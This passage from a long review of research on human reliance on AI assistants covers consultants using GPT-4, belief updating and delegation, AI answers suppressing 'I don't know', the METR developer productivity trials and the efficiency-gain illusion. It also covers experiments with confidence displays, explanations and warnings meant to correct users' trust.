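This raises a doubt about the shoe project, where the grades also depended on how people judged writing. When Dell'Acqua and colleagues had students with experience of footwear design regrade all 18 tasks, the gains from GPT-4 were slightly larger than before. Adjusting for spelling and grammar made no difference. The original graders were therefore probably not just rewarding tidy prose, though specialists may also be swayed by a well-written answer.

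### When the frontier moves

Much of the finding depends on GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced. A newer model may well pick up the details in the interview notes, and consultants using it would then probably do better on the brand case than those working alone. The gains on the shoe project would also be different. The researchers had looked for a case that GPT-4 would get wrong and tested only one, so even in 2023 the 19-point fall did not estimate how often AI misleads consultants.

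Trained people working on a familiar kind of problem, with their bonuses at stake, often failed to notice that a plausible answer was wrong. This result is less specific to GPT-4, since the same thing could happen with any model that still makes mistakes. The harm depends on how common those mistakes are and how easily people can check for them.

Each new model can also make an accurate belief out of date. Someone who learned in 2023 that a chatbot could not analyse a business case may still be doing this work by hand when a newer model would do it better. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that a new model may bring a task inside the frontier of what AI can do well. Users won't find this out unless they test the model on that task again.

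### From one task to the next

No consultant did both projects, so the experiment could not show whether success on one task makes people trust an AI too much on another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this. In that study, 240 US adults used one AI assistant for three tasks and, after every answer, reported how accurate they thought the assistant was.

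The participants checked sentences for grammatical errors, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures. Each participant did ten problems of each kind, for a total of 7,200 across all participants, and the researchers varied the order of the tasks. The AI assistant was simulated, with scripted answers that were right on 30% of the grammar problems, 60% of the trips and 90% of the picture questions. Before seeing the AI's answer to each problem, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI do so. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one.

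Before each task, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next problem right and how confident they were in their own ability. They also said how they would judge the AI's chances if its next answer turned out to be right, and if it turned out to be wrong. After each problem, they rated the AI and themselves again.

The hypothetical questions let Biswas and colleagues work out how far each person's belief ought to move. Their standard was Bayes' rule, the mathematical rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For a series of right and wrong answers, it gives

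change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n + t)

The outcome is 100% for a right answer and 0% for a wrong one, and t is the number of answers seen so far, including this one. The number n measures how firmly the person held their starting belief, as if they had seen n answers before the task began.

Suppose someone starts at 60% and says they would move to 64% after a right answer and 54% after a wrong one. Then n = 9, because (100 − 60) / 10 = 4 and (0 − 60) / 10 = −6. After ten answers from the AI, the person should end at 76% if nine were right and 44% if only three were.

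In the experiment, people changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule required (52%). At that rate, the person in the example would put the AI's accuracy on grammar at 68% after seeing it get nine of ten answers right, and at 52% after seeing it get three right. In the second case, they would still think the AI more likely than not to be right, despite seeing it fail seven times out of ten. But even with perfect updating, ten answers would not have brought their belief close to the AI's real accuracy of 30%.

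People may have been less sluggish than the 52% figure suggests. Answers to hypothetical questions are only a rough guide to how firmly someone holds a belief, and errors in n would tend to make the measured rate too low. The figure comes from fewer than half of the 7,200 problems, because many answers failed the strictest quality checks. Looser checks gave similar rates of 47% to 49%.

### How much belief carries over

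People who thought better of the AI at the end of one task also expected more of it at the start of the next. A ten-point difference in the earlier belief went with a difference of about three points in the later one. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people carry their impressions from task to task when they should start afresh.

Some of this pattern probably reflects differences between people. Someone who is optimistic about AI will tend to give high ratings at the end of one task and at the start of the next, even if nothing carries over. Starting beliefs were about eight points higher for each step up a five-point scale of general trust in automation. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, a rating ten points higher at the end of one task predicted a rating only 0.4 points higher at the start of the next. That estimate is probably too low, because a person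 who happens to start their second task with a high rating will tend to finish it with one too, which makes their starting rating on the third task look like a fall.

The tasks came in random order, so a better test of carry-over is whether people expected more of the AI after a task it had done well. They expected slightly more, so carry-over seems real but small. Each additional ten points of the AI's actual accuracy on one task raised people's starting belief about the next by 0.9 points, so going from the worst task to the best would raise it by about five points.

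Participants may have been reasonable to use the AI's performance on one task to predict its performance on others, because an AI that does well on one task is often more capable in general. They did not know that the researchers had set its accuracy on each task separately.

A larger problem was that people could not tell in advance which task the AI was good at. At the start of the second and third tasks, after adjusting for earlier beliefs, people expected the AI to be about as accurate on picture questions as on grammar. If anything, they expected it to be 2.5 points less accurate on picture questions, when it was actually 60 points more accurate. Nobody could have known the scripted figures, and a real chatbot might be good at grammar. But a user who relied on these expectations would have trusted the AI far too much on grammar and too little on picture questions.

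### Whether beliefs predicted delegation

People were more likely to let the AI answer if they thought it was accurate, and less likely if they were confident in themselves. With both ratings in the same statistical model, a ten-point higher rating of the AI's accuracy raised the odds of delegating by 21%, and a ten-point higher rating of self-confidence cut them by 14%. Lee and Moray had found the same pattern in their simulated pasteurisation plant.

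Belief in the AI only partly determined whether people delegated. If someone has a 30% chance of delegating, raising their belief in the AI by 20 points increases that chance only to about 39%. Under the comparison rule, a change of that size would often switch a person from never delegating to always delegating. Biswas and colleagues call belief the main influence on delegation, but its effect was only slightly larger than that of self-confidence, and the margins of error overlap.

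People in the experiment also had better conditions for learning than most chatbot users have, because they saw the correct answer within moments of every decision and rated the AI's accuracy each time. A programmer may find out quickly whether a chatbot's code runs, but someone who asks it about history or law may never learn that the answer was wrong.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

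People who get no feedback can still avoid giving a wrong answer by admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people rarely did this when an AI offered them an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

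The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that the AI would be likely to make something up. They used Step 3.5 Flash because it was easy to build into their survey and nearly always got questions about such details wrong. Participants in the first experiment could ask the live model each question. In the later experiments, they saw saved answers from the model.

Without AI or payment for accuracy, people declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the time, depending on the experiment, compared with between 1% and 6% with AI. Whether they had to ask for the AI's answer or saw it automatically made little difference.

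Three of the experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the results of the third study, which reminded people of these payments before every question. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the other two columns.

| | Right | Declined to answer | Wrong |
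|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 27.8% | 31.7% | 40.5% |
| AI, no payment | 10.5% | 1.7% | 87.8% |
| No AI, payment | 26.9% | 40.7% | 32.4% |
| AI, payment | 16.0% | 7.8% | 76.2% |

Without payment, the AI increased the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. About 30 of those points came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer, and 17 from people who would otherwise have answered correctly. Across the experiments without payment in which the researchers scored accuracy, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%.

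People with AI did little better than they would have by copying its answer every time. One of the three saved answers about a cartoon turtle was "green", which the marking scheme accepts, although Marcoccia and colleagues describe the saved answers as incorrect. One of the three about the football team was white with blue trim, and the scheme accepts "white". Someone who copied every answer could therefore have been right up to 11% of the time. Participants with AI and no payment were right 7% to 11% of the time.

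With payment, people asked for the AI's answer less often (4.5 times out of six, down from 5.3 in the third study), declined slightly more often and got more answers right. But they still did much worse than people without AI. Under the payment rule, the average participant in the third study would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and 36 cents with it. The researchers had expected payment to have less effect on how often people declined when they had AI, but found no clear sign of this. They did not record whether people looked up the answers elsewhere, so it is unclear how some participants were able to overrule the AI.

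Some people may have declined to answer out of indifference, not because they realised they didn't know the answer. The basic fee was only 30 pence, and the researchers counted blank answers and random typing as declining. Someone in a hurry would find it easiest to leave a blank if they had no AI answer to copy. Indifference is a less convincing explanation for the people who stood to lose money, though the amounts were small.

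### Confidence borrowed from the AI

The second study asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, their average confidence was 30, close to their accuracy of 28%. With AI, their confidence rose to 76 while their accuracy fell to 10%.

The people who answered despite the risk of losing money had an average confidence of 74 with AI. Answering makes sense at that level of confidence, because if a right answer earns as much as a wrong one costs, answering makes money on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Their mistake was therefore mostly in their belief about the answer rather than in their decision to act on it.

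It is less clear that they had a mistaken belief about AI in general. Marcoccia and colleagues did not ask how accurate people thought the AI was, and they leave open whether people trusted it, found it easier to commit to an answer once they had one, or stopped thinking when they read a fluent reply. Confidence of 76 might be reasonable for someone who has found chatbots right about three quarters of the time on similar questions. That belief would be accurate on average but badly wrong for these six questions, which the researchers picked because the AI failed on them.

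### What questions chosen to mislead can measure

Because the AI was nearly always wrong, the experiments measure how susceptible people are to bad advice, not whether having an AI makes people more or less accurate overall. The same willingness to accept its answers would help people if the answers were usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues say they wanted to isolate this behaviour, not estimate how accurate AI assistants are.

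Judging by the third study, people who copied every AI answer would get more right than people who had neither AI nor payment if the AI was right more than about 28% of the time. The AI would have to be more accurate if wrong answers counted against them, because people without AI avoid some mistakes by declining to answer. If a wrong answer lost as much as a right one gained, the AI would have to be right about 44% of the time.

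Newer models may already pass both thresholds on these questions. In July 2026, the researchers tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on them. All three failed to identify the car that a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they were often right on the other questions. A person who copied one of these models' answers would probably have done better than someone without AI, but would still have confidently named the wrong car.

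Varying how often the AI is right would give a better idea of its overall effect. Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments in which Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly varied the AI's accuracy. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect. But those experiments did not measure how often people declined to answer. Nobody has yet tested whether people give up saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right, in which case the habit would do much less harm.

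## Programmers who misjudged how much AI sped up their work

A person can judge an AI's answers correctly and still be wrong about whether using it saves time. A programmer who accepts only good code from an AI may spend longer writing requests, waiting for replies, checking them and fixing mistakes than it would have taken to write the code by hand. In early 2025, the nonprofit research group METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) found that experienced programmers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

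### Sixteen developers on their own projects

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bugs to fix, and broke up any that would take more than about two hours. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they were free to use any tool or none. Most used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, and recorded how long each one took.

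Before the coin flip, developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After the study, they estimated how much AI had changed their times overall. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and offered them money for accurate predictions.

| | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
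| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured change | +19% |

If a task took 100 minutes without AI, it took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers thought it had taken about 80. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Even a 2% slowdown would mean the developers were wrong to think AI had saved them a fifth of their time. The slowdown measured from screen recordings was almost the same as the one measured from the developers' own time records.

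It is less certain that AI slowed down other developers like them. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalysed the data, assuming that AI's effect varies between groups as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. It put the probability of an average slowdown at 66% to 79%.

The developers had a reasonable idea of which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times, both with AI (0.64) and without it (0.59). But developers don't do the same task both with and without AI, so they have to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. Each developer completed only about eight tasks with AI and seven without, and the tasks varied greatly in length. A difference of 19% would be hard to notice among so few tasks, even for someone who had written down every time.

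### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Four of them concern how well the AI suited the work:

- The developers already knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the code, such as why a strange-looking line had to stay.
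- Its output was unreliable. Developers accepted less than 44% of the code it generated, and when they could use AI they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work.

One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the result away and solved it by hand. The researchers warn that their evidence on causes is only suggestive, because they had too few tasks to compare subgroups reliably.

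They also list the developers' over-optimism as a likely cause. Using AI was optional, so anyone who realised that it was slowing them down could have stopped. The developers may have used AI too much because they thought it saved them time, unlike the fact-checkers, who used theirs too little because they overrated their own judgement. However, the only evidence for this cause is the developers' estimates, which show that they were too optimistic but not that they would have used AI less if they had known it was slowing them down.

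The developers might have kept using AI because it made the work easier. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. A programmer who prefers an easy two hours to a hard hour and a half can reasonably choose AI even knowing it is slower. This would explain why they used AI, but not why they thought it had saved time. Some developers also said that being in an experiment about AI had led them to use it when it wasn't productive.

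AI may also have led the programmers to do more within each task. When they could use AI, they wrote 47% more code relative to the task's forecast length. But this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and more code isn't necessarily better.

### Tasks that developers kept out of the second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then, many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code, which can write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

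Both intervals are consistent with no effect, but METR has a more serious reason for calling the results unreliable. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

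Suppose all of a developer's tasks would take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time by 40% on half of them and makes no difference on the other half. AI then saves 20% overall. If the developer knows which tasks AI speeds up and keeps them all out of the trial, the trial will find no saving. If the developer is wrong about which tasks those are, and AI helps the withheld tasks about as much as the rest, the trial will still find a saving of about 20%.

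The size of the distortion therefore depends on how accurate the developers' expectations are, and METR's first trial gave good reason to doubt them. But a developer can overestimate the average saving and still know which tasks AI helps with most. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found some sign of this in the new data. AI saved an estimated 12% of the time on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across all tasks. If AI would also have saved more time on the withheld tasks, the trial underestimated its benefit, as METR thinks is likely.

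The study had other problems besides optimism. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to do tedious work by hand. Some were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip meant working without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long either job had taken.

### Measuring the gain without taking AI away

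One solution is to give everyone an AI and vary which one they get. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Because METR chose the task, participants could not hold back tasks they wanted AI for. But the pilot compared two AIs, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working alone.

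Developers can also lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to their opinion of it. A US export control order cut off all customers' access to Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compares how often projects accepted code from the model's users before, during and after the suspension. Its control group is developers who had never used the model. Users still had weaker models during the suspension, so this study also compares AIs with each other.

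People's estimates of how much AI helps them depend heavily on what they are asked. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

People can overestimate their gain even if they correctly judge the time saved on each task, because AI changes which tasks they do. METR (2026) describes an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing code changes, with each document or code change taking an hour. AI halves the time for a code change, so the engineer now produces four documents and eight code changes a day. That work would have taken 12 hours without AI, which looks like a gain of 50%. But the original four documents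 and four code changes would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of only 33%. If the engineer divides the day sensibly, the gain in value is between the two. People who also take on work that is hardly worth doing, because AI makes it quick, can appear to save a lot of time but gain little.

This may explain part of the gap between speed and value in the survey, but it can't explain the slowdown in the 2025 trial, where developers chose their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic or too pessimistic, or AI may help less with the work they do.

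The tools have also improved a lot, so a belief that was false in early 2025 may be true now. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that coding agents have more than doubled the output of researchers at Anthropic, where staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa assumes that the extra code is as good as the old, and others at METR disagree with the estimate.

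### Small tasks with a chatbot

Ordinary people doing simple tasks also make this misjudgement. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with samples totalling 2,691 US adults. They used 24 tasks that people could do in under five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, naming five Olympic medallists and summarising a short text. The AI was a GPT-4o chatbot built into the survey page.

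To compare expectations with reality, the researchers asked 600 people to predict how much time and mental effort each task would take with and without the chatbot. Another 1,001 people, 307 of whom also made predictions, did the tasks after being randomly assigned to work alone or with the chatbot. A hidden timer recorded how long they took, and they rated their effort from 1 to 7.

| | Predicted | Actual |
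|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Effort alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People expected AI to save more than seven times as much time as it did, and the actual saving was small enough to be due to chance. They estimated their unaided time well but expected the AI to be twice as fast as it was. Writing the prompt took up much of the time, averaging 49 seconds. On the easier version of each task, using AI took ten seconds longer than working alone.

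Their beliefs about effort were more accurate. AI made the tasks feel easier, by about two thirds as much as people expected. They correctly predicted how much effort the tasks would take with AI but overestimated the effort of working alone. This fits the idea that the METR developers kept using AI partly because it made work feel easier. But in the two studies where participants could choose whether to use AI, those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who didn't. People may have turned to AI when they found a task hard, so the randomised comparison is the better guide.

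### Whether the mistake is specific to AI

Some participants predicted how long the tasks would take with help from a person the researchers described as highly intelligent. They expected this help to save about 11 seconds, compared with 56 seconds for AI. Yu and colleagues conclude that the illusion is specific to AI.

The comparison shows that people expect AI to save them more time than a human helper would. It doesn't show that they are more mistaken about AI, because nobody did the tasks with a human helper and we don't know how much time one would have saved. People overestimated AI's saving by 48 seconds. They would have been just as wrong about the human if asking for help had made them 37 seconds slower, which is quite possible when they have to explain a sum to a stranger and wait for the answer. The researchers did not ask about other tools, such as a calculator or a search engine,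 so people may make the same mistake with any tool that gives quick answers but takes time to use.

The results do rule out a general inability to judge time, since people predicted their unaided times accurately on average.

### What people learned from using AI

Of the 592 participants in Yu and colleagues' last study, some first did two tasks with AI, others did two tasks alone, and a control group did none. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The control group used AI about as often as those who had started alone, so the difference came from having used AI earlier rather than from practice working without it.

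Using AI also made people's beliefs about time slightly less accurate. Most participants agreed at the end that the easy tasks were faster to do alone, but those who had started with AI agreed less strongly, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Their beliefs about effort did not change measurably. The participants gave these ratings after choosing how to do the last two tasks, so some may have been justifying their choice. They may also have kept using AI out of inertia, like the operators in the simulated pasteurisation plant, who tended to stay in the mode they were already using. Two tasks in one session are too few to show what people learn over months.

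The METR developers had much more practice but learned little from it about how much time AI saved them. Their estimate fell only from 24% to 20%, and even that drop may reflect the change from forecasting each task to giving one overall figure. They also did not clearly get faster with AI over their first 50 hours with Cursor. The one developer who had reported more than 50 hours of experience worked faster with AI. But another developer, whom AI had slowed down, later told the researchers that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. Including both developers lowered the estimated benefit for experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero.

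## Experiments that try to correct users' beliefs

The METR developers kept overestimating how much time AI saved them, so practice alone doesn't always correct a mistaken belief. Researchers have tried to correct such beliefs by showing people an AI's confidence, telling them where it fails, explaining its answers or warning them to be careful.

Any of these remedies can change how often people follow an AI without improving their decisions. A warning, for example, could make people behave like the sceptics who checked emissions figures, catching more of the AI's mistakes but also rejecting more of its right answers. Evaluating a remedy therefore requires measuring its effect both on how often people follow wrong advice and on how often they follow right advice.

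Beliefs about an AI's overall accuracy affect how much people rely on it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Kokje and others told people different accuracy rates for the same AI. People followed it more when the stated rate was high. The recruiter experiment could not show this, because its better-sounding AI also gave better advice. But a belief about overall accuracy applies equally to every answer, so changing it tends to move both numbers in the same direction.

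### Showing how confident the AI is

A confidence score differs from one answer to the next, so it could help people decide which answers to accept. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People first answered alone. They then saw an AI's answer, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own.

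The researchers scripted the AI to be right on ten of the 20 puzzles. On eight puzzles its confidence label was a good guide, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven the label was misleading, with high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. On the other five the AI expressed medium confidence. Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label was a good guide. When the label was misleading, accuracy rose by only 2 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

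Fregosi and colleagues report the effects of wrong and right advice as odds ratios. For people who started out right and got wrong advice, the ratio of giving up the right answer to keeping it was 0.14 when the AI expressed low confidence and 0.46 when it expressed high confidence. People therefore gave up right answers more readily when the AI expressed high confidence. For people who started out wrong and got right advice, the ratio of keeping the wrong answer to switching was 5.96 with low confidence and 0.53 with high confidence. They usually rejected right advice when the AI expressed low confidence and accepted it when confidence was high.

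The results can be explained without the researchers' suggestion that participants may have sensed when the labels were misleading. A wrong answer with an accurate label is a wrong answer with low confidence, so the figures for "calibrated" and "low-confidence" wrong advice describe the same cases. Participants followed the labels even though everyone saw accurate and misleading ones mixed together, and the labels were accurate on only 8 of the 15 puzzles where the AI expressed high or low confidence. The puzzles also differed between the two sets, so some of the gap in accuracy may come from their difficulty.

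Exaggerating an AI's confidence can improve people's decisions. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) made an AI's advice seem more confident than it was, adjusting it to how people respond to advice, and people performed better. According to Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, people tended to ignore advice that sounded unsure, even when the AI's answer was better grounded than their own. Exaggeration offsets this mistake without correcting it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, for the fact-checkers, the benefit would disappear once people learned what the exaggerated numbers meant.

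Even an honest confidence score may be of little help when a user and an AI disagree, which is when it matters most. *AI, Take the Wheel* studied quiz matches in which 23 human experts teamed up with 16 AI agents. When a person and an AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was hardly better than chance as a guide to who was right. Such a score could still look accurate across all questions, because it would be high on the easy ones where everyone agrees.

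### Learning caution from a cautious AI

People also misjudge themselves, and an AI with inaccurate confidence scores may help with that. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, Hegeman and colleagues (2026) asked 300 novices to estimate the probability that a white blood cell in an image was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. The novices judged 100 images and learned the answer after each. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each, and finally judged 180 with neither answers nor AI.

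All participants had the same AI, which was right about 94% of the time, but they saw its predictions in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because it had learned from people's probability estimates. Another group saw corrected probabilities, which matched the AI's accuracy and were therefore nearly always close to 0% or 100%. The third group saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

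Only the group with the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated, while calibration in the other two groups barely changed. That group's calibration error, the average squared gap between the probabilities they gave and how often the cells were blasts, fell from about 0.063 to 0.041. All three groups became three or four percentage points more accurate, with no clear difference between them.

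The novices were far too confident at first. They were right about 70% of the time, but nearly half of the probabilities they gave were at most 10% or at least 90%. According to the fitted curves, when a typical participant in the overcautious group gave a 90% probability at the start, the cell was a blast only about two thirds of the time. By the end, it was a blast about 77% of the time. Seeing a more accurate judge give moderate probabilities seems to have led these participants to do the same. An AI that was nearly always certain didn't provide that example, even though its certainty was justified.

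The participants who saw probabilities moved all their answers towards the middle and did not learn which cells were difficult. If they had learned this, their judgements would have contained more information about individual cells than those of the group that saw no probabilities, and Hegeman and colleagues found no sign of this.

These results don't contradict those from the logic puzzles, because Fregosi's participants could see the AI's answer when they made their final choice, whereas Hegeman's had to judge without it. A cautious display might teach people about their own limits and still make them too ready to overrule the AI while using it. The novices also took their final test in the same session as the training, so their improvement may not last. A useful next experiment would give this training to people like the fact-checkers, who overrated their own information, and then test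 whether they used an AI better.

### Telling people where the AI fails

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared several kinds of information about an AI's accuracy. They gave 272 US adults the age, job, education and other details of real Californians and asked whether each Californian earned more than $80,000. One group answered without the AI's help, while the other four saw predictions from an AI that was right on 32 of the 40 cases that counted.

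The first of these four groups saw only the AI's prediction. The second also learned that the AI was right 80% of the time, and the third saw the AI's confidence in each prediction. The fourth learned the AI's overall accuracy and how often it had been right about similar people. To calculate the accuracy for similar people, the researchers trained a second model on the first one's mistakes and used it to group those people together.

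The researchers chose the AI's eight mistakes so that these warnings would be useful for half of them. The confidence and the accuracy for similar people were both below 80% on four of the mistakes and misleadingly high on the other four. The table gives approximate rates for a typical participant, calculated from the paper's regressions.

| Shown with the prediction | Right advice followed | Mistakes with a warning followed | Mistakes without a warning followed |
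|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 62% | 85% |
| Overall accuracy | 94% | 70% | 88% |
| Confidence in this prediction | 96% | 50% | 94% |
| Accuracy for similar people | 97% | 48% | 91% |

Both kinds of case-by-case information led people to follow more correct advice. They also led people to reject more of the wrong advice that came with a warning, but to accept more of the wrong advice that didn't. The last two effects nearly cancelled out, so people followed about as much wrong advice as before, and most of their gain came from following correct advice.

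People were right 78.0% of the time alone, 79.0% when they saw only the AI's prediction, and 79.6% when they also learned its overall accuracy, though that last gain could easily be chance. They reached 82.5% with the confidence scores and 81.5% with the AI's accuracy for similar people, both slightly above the AI's own 80%. How well this would work elsewhere depends on what share of an AI's mistakes come with a warning. In this experiment the researchers set that share at half, and the model they trained to spot mistakes was right only 66% of the time.

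In Behzad and colleagues' experiment, the group given confidence scores had a higher average than the group given information about strengths and weaknesses, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The groups also did not differ measurably in how well they said they understood the AI. Behzad and colleagues nevertheless conclude that information about strengths and weaknesses works slightly better than confidence scores.

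Everyone learned after every decision whether they had been right, including in ten practice rounds, so even people who saw only the AI's predictions could work out roughly how good it was. That may be why stating its overall accuracy added so little. Feedback could also have taught people how far to trust the confidence scores. Because every group got feedback, the experiment can't show whether the scores would help someone who never learns the outcome, as is normal for a radiologist. A 2024 experiment by Ahn and others did vary feedback separately, and Behzad and colleagues report that feedback raised people's trust in the AI but had only a modest effect on their performance.

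### Explanations and forced reflection

An explanation could help people more than a confidence score if it lets them see that the AI's reasoning is wrong. In 2021, Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, using an AI about as accurate as the participants. People judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test. They did better with the AI's help than they or the AI would have done alone, but adding explanations to the AI's confidence scores didn't improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

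Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people were not thinking about the AI's explanations. They asked 199 people which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. People followed wrong advice less often with these "cognitive forcing" designs than when they saw the explanation immediately. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

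Later tests of explanations have had mixed results. Kokje and colleagues cite studies in which explanations improved decisions, made no difference or increased over-reliance. In one of these, by Papenkordt in 2024, people could ask for an explanation. They rejected correct advice less often but accepted wrong advice as often as before. Similarly, explanations helped people in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* because they followed the AI more often, though they got no better at spotting its mistakes.

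Kokje and colleagues tested delayed advice without written explanations. People living in Germany judged whether two faces belonged to the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically for half the pairs and could request it for the other half, which they did only 27% of the time.

Having to ask for the AI's answer made no clear difference to people's overall accuracy. When the AI was right, their odds of answering correctly were 13% lower than when they saw its answer automatically, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. When it was wrong, their odds were about 40% higher, but there were too few such cases to rule out chance. People avoided some bad advice by not asking for it, but they also missed some good advice. When they asked, they tended to follow the answer, probably because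 they asked when they were unsure.

In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could ask to see its rating of how similar the two faces were. This helped even less. People asked for the rating in 13% of cases, and they seem to have done so mostly when they already doubted the AI. They then followed its answer less often, even though it was usually right.

A third experiment, with 86 people, showed the AI's answer only when it contradicted the person's first answer. People kept their own right answer 84% of the time when the advice was wrong, and switched to the AI's answer 59% of the time when it was right. These percentages leave out the cases in which the person and the AI made the same mistake, so they don't by themselves show healthy scepticism. In those cases, people never saw the advice and had no reason to reconsider. The table includes all cases.

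| | Advice always shown | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI when it was right | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| Final answer matched the AI when it was wrong | 28.3% | 37.6% |
| Correct answers overall | 92.3% | 93.2% |

By this measure, people ended up agreeing with the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Their first answers were right about 88% of the time, so the advice helped. Their final accuracy was slightly above the AI's own 92.5%, but not significantly higher than when they always saw the advice. With an AI this accurate, rejecting right advice lowers accuracy more than accepting wrong advice does, because far more of the advice is right.

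### Telling people to be sceptical

The easiest remedy is a warning. Many chatbots tell users that the AI can make mistakes and that they should check its answers. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a similar instruction on 131 people in Germany. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types according to rules they had to work out, and others judged whether images were real or AI-generated. Everyone sorted 216 images alone and later did the task again with advice that supposedly came from an AI.

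The researchers told both groups that the AI was very good but could make mistakes. They told one group to use its advice. They told the other to be cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it, and said that human intuition was a useful guide to its errors. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then got steadily worse until it was right less than half the time, and then recovered.

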